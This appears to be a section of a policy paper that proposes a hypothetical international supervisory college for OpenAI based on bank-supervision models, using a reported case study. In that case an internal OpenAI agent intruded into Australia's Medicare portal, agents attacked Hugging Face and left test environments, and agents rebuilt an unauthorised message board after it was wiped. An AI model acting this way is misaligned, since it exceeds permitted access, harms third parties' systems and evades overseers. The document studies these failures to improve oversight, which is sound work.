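In *From principles to practice*, Borgogno and Perrazzelli (2025), who work at Italy's central bank, propose that each country start by coordinating its own authorities for finance, competition, data protection, telecoms and intellectual property. A Dutch group of eight authorities, for example, met ten times in little more than a year. National groups would then share knowledge, data and tools with foreign counterparts in a "community of practice". A British forum of regulators began something similar in 2023 with groups from Australia, the Netherlands and Ireland. Such a community would be a network, since its members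 would compare methods without jointly overseeing any particular developer. But the proposal would also help a college decide who speaks for a country that has several relevant regulators.

In *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, Mehta (2026) makes the proposal closest to bank regulation. It covers the systems that developers use internally. Developers and outside testers would report dangerous abilities, security breaches and signs of lost control to a national coordinator, which would pass each report to specialists able to act on it. Riskier systems would need stronger controls, just as banks with riskier assets need more capital. Coordinators in the United States, Britain, the EU and elsewhere would use the same reporting form and recognise one another's work. Mehta bases this international part on the Basel Committee, so it too is a network.

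Rosenbacke and colleagues propose an independent supervisor inside each developer, paid from a fund that all the developers contribute to. The supervisor could stop a large training run, a release, or a decision to let agents operate outside a test environment. A contract could create these powers before any law did. Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with bank supervisors does not hold across borders.

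A fifth proposal, from Mengesha (2026) in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, draws on nuclear safety, pandemic planning and infrastructure protection. A public authority would keep a registry of emergency plans, in which developers, cloud companies and government agencies would each write down what would make them act and what they would then do. They could find conflicts between their plans before a crisis, as the members of a bank's crisis management group try to do.

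None of these five works sets out a full supervisory college, with a list of home and host regulators, a chair and a procedure for disagreements. One likely reason is that a bank college starts with a home supervisor that already has access to the bank's internal information, and frontier AI developers have no such supervisor.

### A hypothetical college for OpenAI

The following college for OpenAI is hypothetical, and none of these researchers has proposed it. It applies the Basel Committee's principles for bank colleges and borrows from the five proposals where they fit. The deadlines are illustrative.

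CAISI, the federal testing body, would chair the college because it already tests OpenAI's models by agreement. It cannot give OpenAI orders, so two other American authorities would also be members. The Commerce Department, which CAISI is part of, controls exports, and California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, has a law on incident reports.

A host regulator would join the core college if it could either test frontier models well or give OpenAI binding orders. Britain's AI Security Institute would qualify for its testing ability and the EU's AI Office for its legal powers. A wider college would be open to any country whose government or essential services relied heavily on OpenAI's models, and to any country that one of OpenAI's systems had harmed. In banking, the home supervisor decides which hosts to admit, but these colleges would admit members by published criteria, because an American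 chair might otherwise exclude a country over an unrelated dispute.

Australia would probably belong to the wider college. Its obvious representative in mid-2026 was the AI Safety Institute, which had A$30 million in funding but only an advisory role, according to IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan*. The institute could receive a warning but would have to persuade other agencies to act on it.

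OpenAI would tell the core college about a major release 30 days in advance, the maximum period in Hassabis's plan for an American standards body. Members would share their test results and state how much access the testers had. Mehta's simple measure for this multiplies the hours of testing by one factor for the testers' independence and another for their access. If a fully independent team tests a model for 1,000 hours with full access to its weights, both factors are 1 and the result is 1,000. If the team can only send the model questions, the access factor is 0.2 and the result is 200. Mehta says these values are placeholders, but even a rough figure would make it harder to pass off a light test as a thorough one.

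Incident reports would have a shorter deadline. If OpenAI learned that one of its systems had entered someone else's computers without permission, it would have 72 hours to tell the college's chair and the member for the affected country. New York's law sets the same deadline for incident reports. The duty would apply even if the system had done no damage, because a harmless intrusion can reveal a fault that later causes a serious intrusion.

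The college would need strict limits on what members could see. OpenAI would never hand over its models' weights. Results on weapons or hacking would stay in the core college, and members would read them on secure premises. Only the affected country would receive the technical details of an intrusion until it had fixed the flaw, since any other member could use them to break in. Mehta also recommends laws that restrict how officials may use safety reports and penalize misuse. Without such laws, a government could use the reports to monitor companies' capabilities or to punish a company it disliked.

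The members would jointly decide only on a scale for the severity of incidents, a yearly plan for tests, a common assessment of OpenAI's risks, and the questions they put to the company. A joint team could inspect OpenAI, as European and national officials do with banks' technology suppliers. Each authority would keep its power to give orders and would file a plan of the kind Mengesha describes. British officials would then know in advance whether Washington intended to halt OpenAI's tests after an escape.

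Suppose the AI Office thinks a new model is too dangerous to release and CAISI disagrees. The chair would have ten working days to seek a compromise, such as a delay or extra safeguards. If that failed, both regulators would record their reasons. The AI Office could then use its own powers to restrict the model in the EU while OpenAI sold it in the United States. Host regulators in the EU's former colleges could veto a rating agency's registration, but no American government is likely to let foreigners veto an American company's product. The chair could not stop a host from warning its own government.

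OpenAI could promise all this information in a contract with the members, so the college could start before Congress passed a law. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that a company can withdraw from a contract or move the work elsewhere when halting its work would be expensive, which is when the contract matters most. If OpenAI withdrew, the EU and California could still use their laws to demand some of the same information. Countries without such laws, which included Australia in June 2026, would lose the most.

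### The Medicare intrusion

Early on 19 June, Canberra time, an internal OpenAI agent was researching Australian medical spending. It lacked the safeguards that OpenAI's public models usually have. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, it tried the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. There it found a way to run commands on the server without logging in, read parts of internal files, and created a small test file. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) bases this account on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to Parliament in November. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and that the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor".

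OpenAI recorded the intrusion by 12 August, 54 days later, while reviewing its agents' past behaviour after their attack on Hugging Face. A college could have done little about most of this delay, because OpenAI could not report something it had not noticed. Australian government systems had also failed to detect the intrusion, and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said an investigation would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

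However, OpenAI's engineers had seen some unauthorised traffic from agents in May, according to a brief from the UN's scientific panel on AI that Rosenbacke and colleagues summarise. The engineers did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July, the month of the Hugging Face attack. If the college had required reports of near misses, OpenAI might have reported the May traffic, and outside experts might have pressed it to restrict its agents before one of them reached Medicare. Preventing that intrusion would have been the college's most valuable contribution, but also the least certain, since the engineers closest to the evidence had not recognised the danger.

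After the July audit, members could at least have immediately asked whether agents had entered anyone else's systems. But OpenAI's review covered "billions" of training and test runs, so asking early might have saved only a few days.

Another 29 days passed between OpenAI's record of the intrusion and its first message to the Australian government on 10 September. A college could have helped most with this delay. Under the 72-hour rule, Australia would have heard by 15 August, 26 days sooner. Marles met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the message arrived, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, but the government had still not been formally told. OpenAI had broken no current Australian law. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have told the Australian Parliament that they support mandatory reporting of such incidents,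 according to the Romanian news report *Inteligența artificială a accesat fără autorizație un sistem guvernamental*, so asking them to promise to report within days would have been realistic.

Australia itself caused the last delay. OpenAI sent its message at 2:42 a.m. to an inbox for security tips from the public, and almost 36 hours passed before the cybersecurity team at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, began to deal with it. The team confirmed the flaw on 15 September, after a weekend. The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learned of the incident nine days after OpenAI's email. A college would have given OpenAI a named official to call, so the report would have bypassed the public inbox and reached the institute first. But Services Australia would still have needed time to check the report, and a college could not have made its team work through the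 weekend.

With both changes, ministers would probably have known in the second half of August instead of on 19 September. The agent had done little harm by then, but it had found a flaw that was still there on 15 September, almost three months after the intrusion. A criminal could have found it too. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said that attackers once took about two and a half years to exploit a newly detected flaw and now take about ten hours.

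Other host countries would have benefited too. In November the AI Office was still asking OpenAI which incidents had affected Europe. As a member of the college, it would have heard about the Australian case in August and could have asked OpenAI to search its records for European websites.

A regulatory network could have saved the same 26 days if its members had agreed on what counts as an incident and how quickly a developer must report it, and Australia had written that standard into law. Australia now plans to legislate in 2027 without an international standard. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review, which included mandatory reporting within a fixed time and a new AI safety regulator, but it has not settled the reporting deadline. A good reporting law would also cover every developer, not only OpenAI. For this incident, a network whose standard Australia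 had adopted would have done nearly as well as a college. A college would also have questioned OpenAI about the cause and given all the host countries the same answer.

A global body would have mattered more if the agent had entered a portal in a country with no reporting law and no seat in the college. In October, scientists proposed a body for containment failures, which could have received OpenAI's report and passed it on. That body's records would also have covered other developers. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that, after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and eventually found four incidents in which its models had reached real organisations' systems.

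But the body would have heard nothing until August unless its inspectors could read OpenAI's logs, which would have required American consent. Mengesha cites the International Health Regulations, which require governments to report disease outbreaks within set time limits, as a model for international warnings. Under a similar treaty for AI, the United States would have had to make OpenAI report to it before telling anyone else.

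### Where the comparison with banks breaks down

Each of the roughly 30 banks on the Financial Stability Board's list has its own group of supervisors, but only about ten companies develop the most advanced AI models. Ten colleges would have largely the same members, and most governments have too few experts to staff them all. The American developers could instead share one college, with a separate confidential file for each company. Its members would also notice if the same trick defeated the safeguards of models at two companies, which Mehta argues no single developer can do. But the small number of companies also weakens the regulators, because a country that restricts OpenAI has few equally good suppliers to choose from.

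The lack of a settled home supervisor is a more serious problem. BCCI's college achieved little while no member had authority over the whole bank, and a college for OpenAI would start in a similar position. According to the UN panel's brief, OpenAI wiped a message board that its agents were using to communicate without permission, but the agents built a new one within days of tests restarting. A supervisor with the powers of a bank regulator could have ordered OpenAI to keep the tests suspended until it could explain what had happened. In July 2026 no member of such a college clearly had that power, since even the AI Office could not yet enforce its rules.

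A law of the kind Wills proposes would solve this by giving an American supervisor real authority. Until then, the contract that Rosenbacke and colleagues describe could let an independent supervisor stop the tests. The host countries could also start a smaller college without the United States. Its members would get less information, and only the AI Office would have strong powers, but OpenAI could still notify them of intrusions. Notification does not require an American chair, and in the Medicare case it would have saved more time than any other part of the design.

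Secrecy may prevent a college from sharing much beyond incident reports. Bank supervisors protect commercial secrets, but AI regulators would also have to protect security secrets, because a model that is good at hacking can be used as a weapon. The White House has already asked developers to keep new models from Britain's institute, so a college that insisted on full access to test results might be refused altogether. Incident reports are easier to share because they need not reveal much about the model. OpenAI's email to Services Australia described what the agent had done to the server and offered supporting evidence, without explaining how the agent worked. Secrecy is also a reason to separate a core college from a wider one, although even the core would depend on American permission.

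Bank supervisors also have better measurements and stronger remedies. A bank's assets must equal its debts plus its owners' capital, so an auditor has some chance of catching a false figure. Mehta admits that AI has no equivalent, and proposes an estimate of how much damage a misbehaving model could do:

*Risk = C × A × R*

C is the computing power used to train the model, A is its autonomy and R is its reach into other systems. A and R both run from 0 to 1. A model trained with 10^26 operations and with an autonomy of 0.8 might have a reach of 0.01 in a sealed test environment, which gives a risk of 8 × 10^23. If it escapes and its reach rises to 0.5, the risk is 4 × 10^25, fifty times higher. The estimate would therefore have looked reassuring just before OpenAI's agents left their test environment. Mehta would set a minimum reach for powerful models, but the result would then depend heavily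 on the minimum officials choose.

Mehta replies that the aim is to copy what bank rules do, not their exact design, and that trial exercises could test and correct the estimates. This is a fair defence of a common reporting form, which can be useful even with rough numbers, but a weaker one of controls that tighten or relax automatically when the estimate changes.

When a bank fails, authorities can lend it money, sell it or impose losses on its investors, but they have no similar way to undo the damage from an AI model that is already spreading. A college could still act after the release of a model that OpenAI runs on its own servers, but if a developer publishes a model's weights, the college would have to finish its work before the release, which would be difficult at the current pace. Rosenbacke and colleagues want developers to publish how long each model took to build and how long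 independent experts took to check it. If checking regularly took longer than building, the college's members would know they were falling behind and could ask for more staff or a delay.

The United States and China would not join each other's colleges. Their rivalry is less of an obstacle to colleges than to a global agency, because each college needs only one home government. China's Cyberspace Administration could chair a separate college for DeepSeek or Alibaba, with host regulators from the countries that use their models. Singapore or Brazil might belong to both. Each government would worry that a shared member might leak secrets to the other, so that member would probably have to stay in the wider colleges, where it would see incident reports but no detailed test results.

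However, two separate colleges could not stop a race between their home governments. Unlike Credit Suisse's supervisors, the members of each college might not want the same outcome. An American or Chinese chair that believed a delay would help the other country's developers would have a strong reason to overrule cautious hosts. Hosts could restrict the model in their markets, but the home government might retaliate by cutting off access to other models, as Washington briefly cut off foreign users of Fable 5. Neither college's normal channels would cover an escaped agent that crossed from one side to the other. If an OpenAI agent entered a Chinese government website, the report would have to go through the incident line that Trump and Xi agreed to open.
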